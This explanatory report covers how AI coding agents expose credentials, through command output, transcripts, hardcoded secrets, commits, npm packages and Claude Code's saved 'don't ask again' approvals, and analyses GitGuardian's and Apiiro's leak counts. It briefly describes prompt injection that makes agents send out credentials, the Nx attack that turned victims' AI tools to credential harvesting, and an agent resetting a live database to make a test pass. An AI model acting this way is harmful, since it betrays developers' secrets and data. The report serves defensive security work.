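# Secret and credential exposure when AI assistants write and run shell code

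## How a coding agent comes into contact with secrets

A secret, or credential, is any string that grants access to a system, such as an API key, database password, access token or private key. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, calls the kinds that developers commonly keep "bearer secrets", because whoever holds one can use it from any machine for anything it permits. A hardcoded secret is written directly in source code or a configuration file, so anyone who gets the file gets the secret. A leaked secret is valid if it still works when someone tests it against the service it belongs to.

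A coding agent is an AI model that can use tools to read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. It runs commands through a shell, a program that carries them out with the rights of the user who started it. Developers kept secrets where their shells could read them long before agents existed, but the programs they ran mostly did one known job and printed to the developer's own screen. An agent chooses its commands as it works, and their output goes to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers.

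### Completion, chat and agents

Older AI coding tools have much less reach than agents because they don't run commands. Code completion suggests the next words or lines in the file the developer has open, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. A chat assistant answers with text that the developer must copy into the project. Both can still handle secrets, since a completion tool may suggest a hardcoded password and a developer may paste a key into a chat.

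*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts these tools into six levels, from 0 to 5, by what the software may do without permission and what a person still approves. It singles out the moves to levels 3 and 4 as important for security. At level 3 the software starts to execute commands, so a mistake can affect the developer's machine, a build server or any connected service. At level 4 the person stops approving individual steps and reviews only the finished outcome, so a mistake can reach shared systems before anyone looks. The levels describe how a tool is used, so the same agent may be at level 2 when a developer approves every change and at level 4 when it works unattended in the cloud.

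Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the extent of its coding agent's access: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

### Where developers keep secrets

The usual advice to programmers is to keep passwords in environment variables instead of source code. An environment variable is a named value that a shell passes to every program it starts. The code reads the value of `DATABASE_PASSWORD`, for example, and whoever runs the program supplies it. Many projects supply it from a file named `.env`, a plain text file in the project folder with one name and value per line. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) rightly describes such a file as a convenience for developers and not a security boundary. The file keeps a secret out of the code but doesn't stop a program on the same machine from reading it.

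Other secrets are stored in the user's home directory. The command-line tool for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, stores access keys in a plaintext file named `credentials` in the `.aws` folder, according to AWS's documentation, and caches temporary credentials in folders next to that file. The private keys developers use to log in to remote machines over SSH are also files. Some keys also require a passphrase, according to *Unsecured Credentials*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, but a key without one works for anybody who copies the file. The shell also keeps a history file of the commands a user has typed, including any passwords, which MITRE notes users often type as part of a command.

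A coding agent can reach a developer's secrets without breaking in, because programs inherit access from the program that starts them. On Linux, a new process (a running program) receives a copy of its parent's environment (Linux man-pages, *environ(7)*). It also inherits copies of the parent's user and group identities (Linux man-pages, *credentials(7)*), which the kernel uses to decide which files the process may open. So if a developer starts an agent from a terminal and the agent starts a shell that runs a test, the test runs as the developer. It can read the developer's `.env` file, cloud keys and SSH keys unless something in that chain deliberately removes access.

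Environment variables also gather the secrets of many services in one place, as *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out, and a program that reads them leaves no trace in the file system. *CWE-526*, an entry in MITRE's list of software weaknesses, adds that programs often inherit variables they don't need. Where encryption is not feasible, MITRE prefers a properly protected configuration file. This probably helps little with an agent, which normally runs as the user who owns the file. A developer can also define a variable in front of a single command, so that only that command and any processes it starts receive it, but this puts the value into the text of the command.

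### One turn, step by step

Suppose a developer opens an agent in a project folder and asks it to find out why the test for the order page cannot connect to the database. The database password is in `.env`, along with a key for a payment service. The test fails because it tries port 5433 while the database listens on port 5432, so the agent can fix it without knowing the password.

The agent's software first assembles a prompt. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the prompt contains general instructions, a list of the tools the model may request, a note on permissions, any instruction files, the name of the current folder and shell, and finally the developer's message (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). It contains the password only if the developer pasted it in with an error message or wrote it into an instruction file. The software then sends the whole prompt to the model.

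The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call. In Codex, a shell tool request contains a command and optional details such as a working folder and a time limit. Here the model proposes running the failing test, and the request is only text that contains no secret.

Next, the software checks the command against its approval rules, the stored settings that determine which commands may run without asking, and it may ask the developer to approve the command. In recent versions of Claude Code, a separate classifier model does most of this reviewing by default. The human or model reviewer sees the command before there is any output, so a command to run the order test looks harmless even though the test will print a password.

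The shell then runs the test, which loads `.env`. The password is now in the memory of the test process and in the environment of any helper program it starts, as it would be without an agent.

A failing test might print an error message that includes the full connection string, with its password. The agent's software captures that output, appends it to the prompt and queries the model again. The password is now in the context window, which is the text the model can see at one time, and has reached the company that runs the model. It also goes into the session transcript, the saved record of messages, commands and output. According to Anthropic, if a tool reads a `.env` file or a command prints a credential, Claude Code writes the value to a transcript file on the developer's disk. The file is unencrypted and protected only by the operating system's file permissions. By default, Claude Code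 deletes it after 30 days.

Printed output appears to be the most common way for agent skills to leak credentials. Skills are installable packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports 1,371 issues across 437 leaking skills, and console logs, debug output and API responses accounted for 1,007 of them. Output that doesn't look like a password can also contain a credential. *SlotGuard* (2026) reports a case from an audit of real session logs in which an agent listed the running processes while debugging, and the list included a command line with a cloud API key that nobody had typed into a prompt.

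If the error message had contained less detail, the model might well have proposed reading `.env` to compare the settings. That command would output the whole file, so the payment key would also enter the context window and the transcript, although it has nothing to do with the fault.

The model may next try to access the database directly by proposing a command with the password typed into it. The secret has now moved from the output into a command, which makes further copies possible. Other programs may be able to read it in a process listing while the command runs. If the developer pastes the command into a terminal, the shell history will probably keep it. Agent software may also log it. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a system that logs every tool call with its arguments to disk, so an innocent request to look through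 the recent logs can bring old credentials back into a reply.

Finally, the model compares the port numbers and proposes an edit to the test's configuration. The edit only needs to change one digit, but if the model writes out the complete connection string, the password becomes a hardcoded secret. The same study of Claw-like agents found this pattern in its test tasks. Credentials that an agent had read earlier were still in its working context, and when a new task required the database host, the agent put the live values into the new file.

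The turn ends with a message to the developer, which may quote the password. The password can also be sent to the model again in later turns. As of January 2026, Bolin writes, Codex resent the full conversation with every request to the model, and a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls. One printed line can therefore cross the network hundreds of times, but every copy goes to the same recipient, so the number of copies matters less than whether the line was sent at all. When the context window fills up, the software replaces the conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's summaries keep the user's requests and key code snippets, so a password inside such a snippet could presumably remain in the summary.

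### Git, CI runners, MCP and skills

So far, only the developer and the model's provider have the password. Four other parts of the developer's environment can spread it further or involve outsiders.

Agents such as Claude Code can write commits, which are saved sets of changes in Git, the version-control system most projects use. They can also open pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a shared project. A hardcoded password can therefore reach a public repository without any person having typed it. The commit stays in Git's history even after someone deletes the password from the current files. For this reason, *Secrets in AI-Generated Code* (2026), by the security software vendor Endor Labs, tells developers to replace a leaked secret first and not to rely on deleting it.

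A continuous integration (CI) runner is a machine that automatically builds and tests code each time the code changes. It often holds the secrets needed to deploy the finished software. Agents also run unattended on these machines, reviewing code or sorting bug reports.

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, such as an issue tracker or a database. The program that provides the tool or data, called an MCP server, usually needs its own secret. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers in which 88% required credentials. The agent's protections also may not cover these servers. For example, the Codex sandbox, which enforces limits on the files and network addresses a command can reach, covers only Codex's own shell tool, and Bolin says MCP tools are responsible for enforcing their own guardrails.

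Skills include scripts as well as instructions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that, without isolation, a skill can reach any file or network address that the user can.

All of these channels can deliver text that a stranger wrote. Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, to make the model follow an outsider's instructions. It works because the context window joins the developer's request, the project's files and command output into one sequence, and nothing enforces a difference between instructions and data. Jha and colleagues note that the difference is especially hard to draw in software projects, whose documentation is full of legitimate instructions to run commands. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent treats hostile text in a project's documentation as part of its task. The resulting commands inherit the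 environment's credentials and send them out over the network, without the attacker having to exploit a software flaw.

### Four outcomes

The same harmless request about a database test can lead to four different outcomes, which people tend to group together as "leaks". Only one of them always requires an attacker.

| Outcome | In the database example | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication in code | The agent writes the password into a test file, and the developer pushes the commit to a public repository | No; an attacker comes in afterwards, by finding the secret while it is still valid |
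| Storage or transmission by the agent's own software | Test output takes the password to the model's provider and into the transcript | No; the software is working as designed |
| Theft by an outsider | Hostile text or a malicious package sends the contents of `.env` to a stranger | Yes |
| Destruction of data | The agent resets the database to get the test to pass, and it turns out to be the live one | No, although an attacker can also bring it about |

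A defence against one of these outcomes may do nothing against another. A program that searches commits for secrets can catch the password in the test file but cannot detect a deleted table. Blocking unknown network addresses makes theft harder, but the agent must still reach its model, so the password in the test output is still sent there. One outcome can also lead to another, because secrets saved on disk in transcripts and `.env` files can later be stolen. According to Ganesan, in the 2025 attack on Nx, a set of build tools, malicious package versions harvested 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines, partly by getting the victims' own AI command-line tools to search for them.

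Unlike the rest, destruction does not require a secret to become visible to anyone. A command that deletes a database uses the access it inherited, and the password may never appear in the output or the transcript. Destruction is also the hardest to reverse. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so a developer can undo the edit, but Anthropic warns that this does not cover changes a shell command makes to a file unless the agent had already used its editing tools on that file in the same conversation. Claude Code cannot undo changes to databases, deployments or other remote systems.

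## Estimating how often AI-assisted code publishes secrets

Publication in code is the easiest of the four outcomes to count, because anyone can search a public repository. The largest count comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, which GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding leaked secrets, published in March 2026. GitGuardian scanned the 1.94 billion public commits made on GitHub in 2025 and found 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets, 34% more than in 2024.

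GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of the commits Claude Code co-authored in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The number of commits it co-authored grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December. Its leak rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human baseline, then fell to 13 in December, level with that baseline.

On public GitHub, the number of leaked secrets per commit fell by about 6% in 2025, because commits grew by 43%, faster than secrets. The number of active developers grew by 33%, so secrets per developer hardly changed. The record total therefore mostly reflects more people publishing more code. AI tools probably contributed to that growth, but this doesn't mean that AI-written code is more likely to contain secrets. Claude Code's co-authored commits accounted for only 0.9% of the year's leaks.

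### Counting secrets and AI-assisted commits

GitGuardian's specific detectors recognise the key formats of known services, while its generic detectors use randomness and context to find passwords and private keys that have no fixed format. The company applies an extra check to results from its more error-prone detectors, and a machine-learning filter removes strings that only look like secrets, including some test and dummy credentials. GitGuardian also excludes repositories with extreme leak rates.

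The choice of filter affects the total. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, a 2026 paper on how agents handle credentials, quotes GitGuardian's original count for 2024 as 23.77 million. The company has since reprocessed its data back to 2021 with a better filter and now puts 2024 at about 21 million, roughly a tenth lower. The reprocessed figures are the right ones for comparing years, but the correction is large. The paper rightly describes the count as a vendor's measurement, not a census, and adds that detecting a credential doesn't establish that it was live.

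GitGuardian counts a commit as AI-assisted if its author is an AI tool's own GitHub account (a bot commit), or if a person made the commit and its message contains a "Co-Authored-By" line with an AI tool's email address. The 3.2% figure covers only commits with one product's co-author line. SC World's headline, *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*, overgeneralizes it to AI coding assistants as a whole.

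This method misses a lot of AI use. It counts developers as working without AI if they copy code from a chat window, accept suggestions from a completion tool or delete the co-author line. Agents capitalise that line differently from GitHub's recommended form, so *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) used a case-insensitive search. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents also leave traces in configuration folders and instruction files, which a search of commit metadata would not find.

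AI-assisted commits without a label are counted in the baseline. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) describes a classifier that uses a pull request's style and structure to identify which of five agents submitted it, and warns that agent-written work may contaminate datasets that researchers treat as human. If a fifth of the baseline commits were unlabelled AI work that leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, the rate for the remaining commits would be about 1.1%, and Claude Code's commits would leak at about three times the human rate instead of twice. The comparison could also be wrong in the other direction, because developers who leave the co-author line in place may check their commits less than those who remove it.

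### What the 3.2% measures

GitGuardian's 1.5% figure looks like the number of secrets divided by the number of commits (28.65 million / 1.94 billion = 1.48%), although GitGuardian describes it as the share of commits that contain an exposed credential. That share must be lower, because some commits contain more than one secret; a single `.env` file often holds several.

The Claude Code figure seems to work the same way. Its co-authored commits made up 0.4% of all commits and 0.9% of all leaks, a ratio of 2.25. Dividing 3.2% by 1.5% gives 2.1, and rounding is enough to explain the difference. The shares imply about 258,000 secrets in 7.8 million commits, or 3.3 secrets per 100 commits.

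The monthly curve doesn't fit these figures. A rate of 3.2% is 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, but the highest month, August, had 31, and an average can't be higher than every value in it. Rounding can't explain the difference, because December had 2.16 million of the year's 7.8 million commits and a rate of 13 per 1,000. Even if every other month had matched August's rate, the yearly average would have been about 26 per 1,000.

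So the yearly and monthly figures must measure different things, and GitGuardian does not explain how they differ. The monthly baseline is also lower than the yearly one, at about 13 per 1,000 (the peak of 31 divided by 2.4) compared with 14.8. Perhaps the monthly series excludes more repositories with extreme leak rates, or counts a repeated secret only once. Until GitGuardian explains the difference, the ratios are safer to use than the percentages.

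### Why the rate rose and fell

Commit length explains much of the difference. From April onward, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as the baseline, according to GitGuardian. If a developer splits the same work into two commits instead of one, the number of leaked secrets stays the same and the rate per commit halves. Dividing by length removes most of the gap:

| Comparison | Calculation | Claude Code relative to the baseline |
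|---|---|---|
| Whole year, per commit | 3.2% ÷ 1.5% | 2.1 |
| Whole year, from shares | 0.9% of leaks ÷ 0.4% of commits | 2.25 |
| Whole year, per line | 2.1 to 2.25 ÷ 2 | about 1.1 |
| August, per commit | 31 ÷ about 13 per 1,000 | 2.4 |
| August, per line | 2.4 ÷ 2 | 1.2 |
| December, per commit | 13 ÷ about 13 per 1,000 | 1.0 |

This adjustment for commit length is rough. Secrets cluster in a few configuration lines, so a commit twice as long doesn't necessarily contain twice as many, and a few very large commits can raise an average. A proper test would compare human and AI-assisted commits of the same size. The per-line figure is still fairer for judging whether an agent is more careless than a person, but the per-commit figure matters more to a reviewer, who has to find the secret in a longer list of changes.

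Commit length may also account for most of the fall in the ratio after August. GitGuardian writes in one place that human and AI-assisted commits had evened out in length by the end of the year, and in another that the AI-assisted ones remained "consistently larger". If the lengths had evened out, shorter commits alone would have lowered the ratio from 2.4 to about 1.2, leaving only the drop from there to 1.0 to explain. If AI-assisted commits were still larger, then by December Claude Code was leaking fewer secrets per line than people were.

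GitGuardian suggests that better model behaviour and changes in the surrounding workflow explain the decline, which it links to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by Anthropic in late September 2025. The timing is weak evidence at best. The curve peaked in July and August, so the decline probably began before the release, and Claude Code's software and its users were changing at the same time.

New developers are another possible explanation. GitGuardian reports that 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. Beginners may both rely more on AI and know less about handling keys, but GitGuardian does not compare leak rates by experience. Beginners alone also wouldn't easily explain why Claude Code's leak rate fell during the months when it was gaining most of its users. The early users may have been unusual, for instance because they were trying out many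 new services at once.

AI applications also need more keys, for models, search services and databases. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, an increase of 81%. New services are a particular problem because GitHub's push protection, which blocks uploads containing secrets it recognises, does not cover their key formats at first. The company found 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI provider DeepSeek alone. But AI-service keys made up only about 4.5% of the year's leaked secrets and about 8% of the total increase. Some of that increase may come from better detection, since the company added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services. GitGuardian does not break down the secrets in Claude Code's commits by type, so the proportion that are AI-service keys is unknown.

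Commit length therefore has the best support. The others are plausible additions, but nobody has separated them from one another. Doing so would require following the same developers before and after they start using an agent.

The monthly curve ends in December 2025, and both the models and the amount of AI-assisted code have changed since then. AI's share of GitHub commits grew tenfold in a year, according to Antipov (2026), *Доля коммитов с участием нейросетей на GitHub выросла в десять раз*, a Russian news report from August. It is not clear which projects this covers. The amount of code matters even if agents now leak at exactly the human rate, because a team whose agents triple its output at the same leak rate will also triple its leaks. At 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, Claude Code's 2.16 million commits in December 2025 would have published about 28,000 secrets in one month.

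Private code probably contains many more secrets than public code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The company suggests that developers tend to be less careful when they think only colleagues can see the code. Internal repositories are also likely to be older and larger than typical public ones, which would raise the share even if developers were equally careful.

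### How often models hardcode credentials in tests

Unlike counts of public commits, a controlled test can separate what the model wrote from what the developer added, by giving several models the same unfinished program. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) tested five models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. Each model completed ten exercises ten times in each of four programming languages, producing 2,000 samples in total. The researchers searched the samples with CodeQL, a program that finds known patterns of weakness in source code.

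Hardcoded credentials made up 7.2% of the weaknesses in Python, 17.7% in JavaScript, 18.5% in Go and 27.8% in Java. Models often wrote them wherever the code had to connect to a database, not just in the exercise designed to provoke them. These percentages are shares of all the weaknesses found, with each type counted once per exercise, so they don't show how often a model hardcodes a credential and can't be compared with the 3.2%.

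Many of these credentials were also placeholders. In one sample, GPT-4.1's code used "yourpassword" as the database password. GitGuardian's filter is designed to discard strings like this. A placeholder can still lead to a leak, because the developer has to put the real password somewhere and the obvious place is the generated code. An agent that has already read `.env` can also fill in the real value itself, as happened in the tests of Claw-like agents described earlier.

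In ordinary chat, real secrets come mostly from users. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched a collection of real conversations about code between users and chatbots and found genuine API secrets in 111 of them. In 84 of those, the user had provided the secret. These 84 conversations contained only 34 different keys, because some users pasted the same prompt repeatedly. With a coding agent, the user doesn't need to provide the key, because the agent can read it from the developer's files.

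Jahromi and colleagues also tested whether instructions help. In one method, they showed the model an insecure sample and told it not to write code like that. In another, they added a checklist of good security practice. Each cut hardcoded credentials by less than half. The prompting method that worked best across all weaknesses was asking the model to write its own security instructions before writing the code. But it increased the number of weaknesses that Gemini 2.0 Flash produced in JavaScript on the exercise about hardcoded credentials.

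The instructions were quite general, though. The researchers' printed example is a checklist that covers input validation and several kinds of attack, and includes an instruction not to make private information visible. It has no instruction to read passwords from environment variables, which a developer worried about secrets would probably include. A specific instruction might well work better, and newer models might follow it more reliably. In a review of the wider literature, Jha and colleagues conclude that prompting alone does not reliably change what models generate, and note that hardcoding is especially likely when a user asks for a complete working example. Adding a line about secrets to a project's instruction file takes almost no effort, but it doesn't replace checking the code.

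Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, had a much larger effect. It reduced the total severity of all weaknesses by 75% to 83% in the four models where it was possible. But the researchers trained the models on secure answers to the same ten exercises they then used as the test, so the results probably overstate how much fine-tuning would help with unfamiliar code. Most developers also cannot retrain the commercial models they use.

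### Copilot and memorised credentials

Early research on insecure suggestions studied GitHub Copilot, then a completion tool. Jahromi and colleagues recount that Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in over 40% of its suggestions in 2021, and that a 2023 replication by Majdinasab and colleagues found them in about 27%. These numbers, which people sometimes cite in discussions of leaked secrets, cover many kinds of weakness and come from exercises that the researchers built to provoke mistakes.

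Jahromi and colleagues reused Python exercises from the replication and found at least one weakness in 52% to 81% of the samples, depending on the model. The models, languages and probably the counting rules differ between the studies, so these figures don't show that models have become worse. But the problem persisted in GPT-5, which had a weakness in 63% of its Python samples and 90% of its JavaScript samples.

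Completion tools could also leak strangers' secrets. Models learn from public code, which contains millions of hardcoded credentials, and they sometimes memorise a string and repeat it exactly. Jha and colleagues report that researchers got commercial completion tools to reveal thousands of credentials from their training code, at least two of which still worked. The victim is whoever published the key before the model was trained. Replacing the key ends the danger, but many owners of leaked secrets never do this.

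Two valid credentials out of thousands is a small yield for an attacker, who can find far more by searching GitHub directly. Agents have since made the context window a more important source than the training data, because a key an agent has just read from `.env` is current and belongs to the project it is working on. Training data may still influence how models write code. Jahromi and colleagues suggest that models write so many placeholder credentials because they learned from public code full of hardcoded ones.

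### Pull requests written by agents

Hardcoded credentials are less prominent in studies of the pull requests that agents submit to open-source projects. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) selected 675 security-related pull requests from 33,596 submitted by five agents, including Codex, Copilot and Claude Code. They ran Semgrep, another program that searches code for weaknesses, on each project before and after the proposed change to count only new problems.

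Of the 675 pull requests, 104 introduced at least one problem. Semgrep reported 853 problems, of which the most common were inefficient regular expressions (306), followed by command injection (110). Hardcoded credentials ranked sixth with 48, so at most 7% of the pull requests introduced one.

Results are similar for undiscussed pull requests, which a project accepts or rejects without any comments. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) reports that 93% to 100% of them, depending on the agent, caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. Hardcoded credentials are not among the most frequent weaknesses it lists, but the list for Claude's accepted pull requests includes a related weakness, writing sensitive information to log files.

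These results don't contradict GitGuardian's. The 48 credentials among 853 weaknesses measure how common one kind of mistake is relative to others, while GitGuardian's 3.2% measures how often secrets appear at all. The pull requests that Rabbi and colleagues studied also went to repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity), where other people usually review changes. GitGuardian scans everything public, including personal accounts, where developers often build prototypes with real credentials.

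The result also depends on how pull requests are selected. Rabbi and colleagues searched for words such as "vulnerability", "injection" and "leak", but not for "password", "credential" or "secret". *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) filtered the same collection differently and found 1,293 security-related pull requests, nearly twice as many as Rabbi and colleagues. Most of these made supportive improvements, such as adding tests or documentation, rather than fixing a specific vulnerability.

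Siddiq and colleagues also found that people took longer to review security-related pull requests and accepted fewer of them. This is reassuring for changes that are clearly about security, but a leaked password is more likely to arrive in an ordinary change, such as a new test or database connection, where the reviewer has no particular reason to look for one.

### Developers' decisions and tools' defaults

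GitGuardian says leaks "ultimately reflect human decisions" because developers can override a suggestion, ignore a warning or ask the model to include a secret. On its blog, the company adds that the higher rate for Claude Code should not be read as a simple tool failure, and describes people making quick decisions under time pressure.

The company sells secret scanning to organisations, and its report recommends its own scanner and ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. A high count helps its sales, as does the idea that developers need help before they commit. This is a reason to check its arithmetic, but not to dismiss its data. The company also published the fall to the human baseline, which makes its most quotable finding less alarming.

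The argument about human decisions is weaker for agents than for completion tools. A co-author line shows that a commit went out under a person's name, but not that the person read it. When Claude Code writes the commit, a developer who reviews only the finished result may never see the line with the password. The developer is still accountable for the code, but that does not prevent leaks. Eric Fourrier, the chief executive of GitGuardian, says in *What a security leader should tell the CEO about leaked credentials*, an interview with Zorz (2026), that people who fear blame tend to delete the evidence of a leak, which leaves the credential working.

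Tool makers also influence the outcome through their defaults and documentation. GitGuardian itself criticises official MCP server setup guides for having developers put keys directly into configuration files. In *Secret protection must scale with software*, a post on GitHub's blog, Erin Havens (2026) goes further than GitGuardian and argues that coding tools which increase the amount of software should also do a larger share of the work of securing it.

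Saved approvals in Claude Code are the clearest case of a default that leaks secrets. When a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it stores the approval in a settings file, and the stored text can include a secret. The security firm Apiiro found more than a thousand secrets in such files in public repositories, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). Many of the developers probably did not know that skipping the prompt would write a secret to a file in their project.

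## Checking the files that agents save and publish

*Claude Code guarda comandos con credenciales en el proyecto* (Blanco, 2026) describes four answers a developer can give when Claude Code asks permission to run a shell command: approve it once, approve it and don't ask again, switch to automatic mode, or refuse. "Don't ask again" adds a rule to `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file in the project folder. The rule may be a pattern such as `npm test *`, which covers every command that begins that way, or it may be the complete command. If the complete command contains a password, the password is saved in the file too.

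Suppose the agent in the database example has read the password and proposes a command that begins `PGPASSWORD=example-password psql`. The developer approves it permanently to avoid being asked again. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* that Claude Code then saves the command character for character as a permission rule. The password stays on disk in plain text after the task is finished. If the command had taken the password from an environment variable, the rule would contain only the variable's name and would permit the same query.

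Secrets can also appear in other parts of a command. *your ai coding assistant just shipped your api keys*, a post by the AI security company Lakera, gives the examples of an API key typed in front of a command and a login token in the header of a web request. A developer writing for ironPeak in February 2026 describes approving commands after glancing at them for half a second, and noticing only later that the settings file, which contained secrets, was already in a repository.

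Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributes it to how Claude Code saves approvals, not to the model. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, Claude Code was the only one it confirmed to write the full approved command into a project file by default. The other 15 may still save secrets to disk in logs, transcripts or files outside the project.

### How the settings file gets past Git

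Git skips untracked files that appear on an ignore list. A project can have its own list in a `.gitignore` file, which is part of the repository. Each developer can also keep a global list, which covers every project on one machine. When Claude Code first writes the settings file inside a repository, it adds the file to the developer's global list, not to the project's `.gitignore`.

Ignore lists, including the global one, have no effect on a file that Git already tracks. If anyone has committed the settings file, Git keeps recording changes to it. Each new "don't ask again" then adds a line to that file, and Cornelißen notes that the developer gets no warning. The next commit that includes all changed files will include the password.

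Cloning the project to another machine copies the project's `.gitignore` but not the first developer's global ignore list. The clone also leaves out any untracked settings file, so the second machine is at risk only if the file arrives some other way, such as in a copied or synchronised folder, or if Claude Code creates a new one there without adding the ignore entry. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) mentions user reports that Claude Code sometimes failed to add the entry at all. A folder that becomes a repository only after Claude Code has written the file may also lack protection.

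Agents often make the commits themselves. Apiiro traced the history of Claude Code's settings file in 1,105 repositories and found that a commit with Claude as co-author had changed it in 539 of them (49%). Claude Code's built-in instructions for making commits include a warning about `.env` and `credentials.json`, but not about the settings file. The 49% doesn't show who first added the file, because a person may have committed it months earlier and the agent may have committed only later additions.

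### What Apiiro found on GitHub

Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November 2026 and published its results on 5 November. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives separate counts of files and secrets, which matters because one file can hold several secrets.

| Where Apiiro looked | Files or repositories | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
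| Current copies of `settings.local.json` | 104,185 files, of which 1,122 held a secret | 1,379 |
| Older versions of that file in Git history | 509 repositories | 734 more |
| Shared `settings.json` files, session transcripts and other agent files | 298 of 76,011 shared settings files held a secret | 426 more (the remainder) |
| Total | 1,994 repositories | 2,539 |

Several press reports confused the number of local settings files with the number of secrets in them. InfoQ reported 1,122 secrets in these files and another 1,160 elsewhere, which adds up to 2,282 rather than Apiiro's total of 2,539. The 1,122 is the number of files, which contained 1,379 secrets. TechSpot made the same mistake when it wrote of "roughly 1,100 exposed secrets".

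Apiiro did not test whether any of the credentials worked. It counted a string as a real secret if it matched a known provider's key format (636 of the 1,379) or was a password or token for a publicly reachable server (the other 743). An AI reviewer then confirmed each candidate. These checks rule out most placeholders, but not passwords that have since changed. One organisation that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key had worked, but it is not known how many of the others did. Apiiro sells security products, so like GitGuardian it has a commercial interest in a high count.

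The age of the files is weak evidence that many of the secrets were still valid. Every affected file was on its repository's default branch, the version that visitors see first, and half had been in their repositories for at least 217 days. An owner who had noticed the leak and changed the password would probably have removed the file too. But some of these projects may be abandoned, and their databases may no longer exist.

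The kinds of secret found match the way the file fills up. Apiiro found 379 database passwords, the largest group, and 122 service-role keys for Supabase, a hosted database service. Blanco points out that each of these 501 credentials can open a database without any further step. Apiiro also found 43 SSH logins to public servers, 23 AWS keys and 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab or the package registry npm. A few secrets gave very broad access, including an administrator's cloud key at a database company and the owner's password for a database of medical records. Apiiro linked secrets to 63 organisations, nearly all software companies.

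Only 1.1% of the public settings files held a secret, but this average is a poor guide for someone who uses Claude Code every day. One in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. A large file usually means that the developer has approved many commands, any of which could include a password. Long commands may also contribute, because connection strings and login headers add to the file's size and are likely to contain credentials. It therefore makes sense to start checking with the project where a developer has used the agent longest.

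The 734 secrets in Git history were not in any of the current copies, so somebody had probably removed them from the file and may have thought the problem was solved. Apiiro also found 211 forks (other users' copies of a repository) that still contained the same secrets as the originals.

### Anthropic's response

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News on 7 November that Claude Code had not so far removed secrets from saved approvals. He said the team was looking into ways to prevent the problem. Two ideas were to have automatic mode catch such cases and to add a basic secret scan to Claude Code. The team wanted to try prototypes first, and Cherny gave no date.

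Cherny also said that people should almost never put these files under version control, and that the public copies exist because "the files were manually created and checked in". This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Claude had co-authored changes to the file in about half of the repositories that Apiiro traced from its set of 539. Cherny could still be partly right if a person committed the file first and the agent then kept committing new versions.

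In the meantime, Cherny recommended using automatic mode, which leaves routine approvals to the classifier, instead of maintaining lists of rules. A commenter replied that automatic mode can still save sensitive commands to the settings files. Cherny called this a "good catch", so the files still need checking in automatic mode. Cherny also recommended turning on secret scanning, which helps, although neither of two widely used scanners found the secrets in 215 of the 1,122 files.

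Anthropic had received earlier reports of the problem. According to TechSpot, a user filed one in Claude Code's public bug tracker in August 2025, and others followed. The tracker automatically closed them all after 60 days without activity, and none led to a fix.

A built-in scan could easily miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. Keeping approvals in a file outside the project folder would avoid this problem, because Git and packaging tools would not pick the file up, whatever it contained, though the password would still be on the developer's disk.

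### The same file in npm packages

Lakera looked for the settings file on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It built a service that downloaded new and updated packages as they appeared and checked their contents. Of about 46,500 packages, 428 contained `.claude/settings.local.json`, and 33 of those files, in 30 packages, contained credentials. SecurityBrief's *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (2026) reported the finding on 22 April and credited it to Check Point, the security company that owns Lakera, so both names refer to the same scan.

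npm builds a package from the files in the project folder, and a file doesn't have to be in Git to be included. Developers can exclude files with a list called `.npmignore`, or name the ones they want in the `files` field of `package.json`. If a project has neither, npm uses the project's `.gitignore`. It doesn't read the developer's global Git list, which is the only place where Claude Code adds its entry. A settings file can therefore stay out of Git exactly as intended and still go out with the next release.

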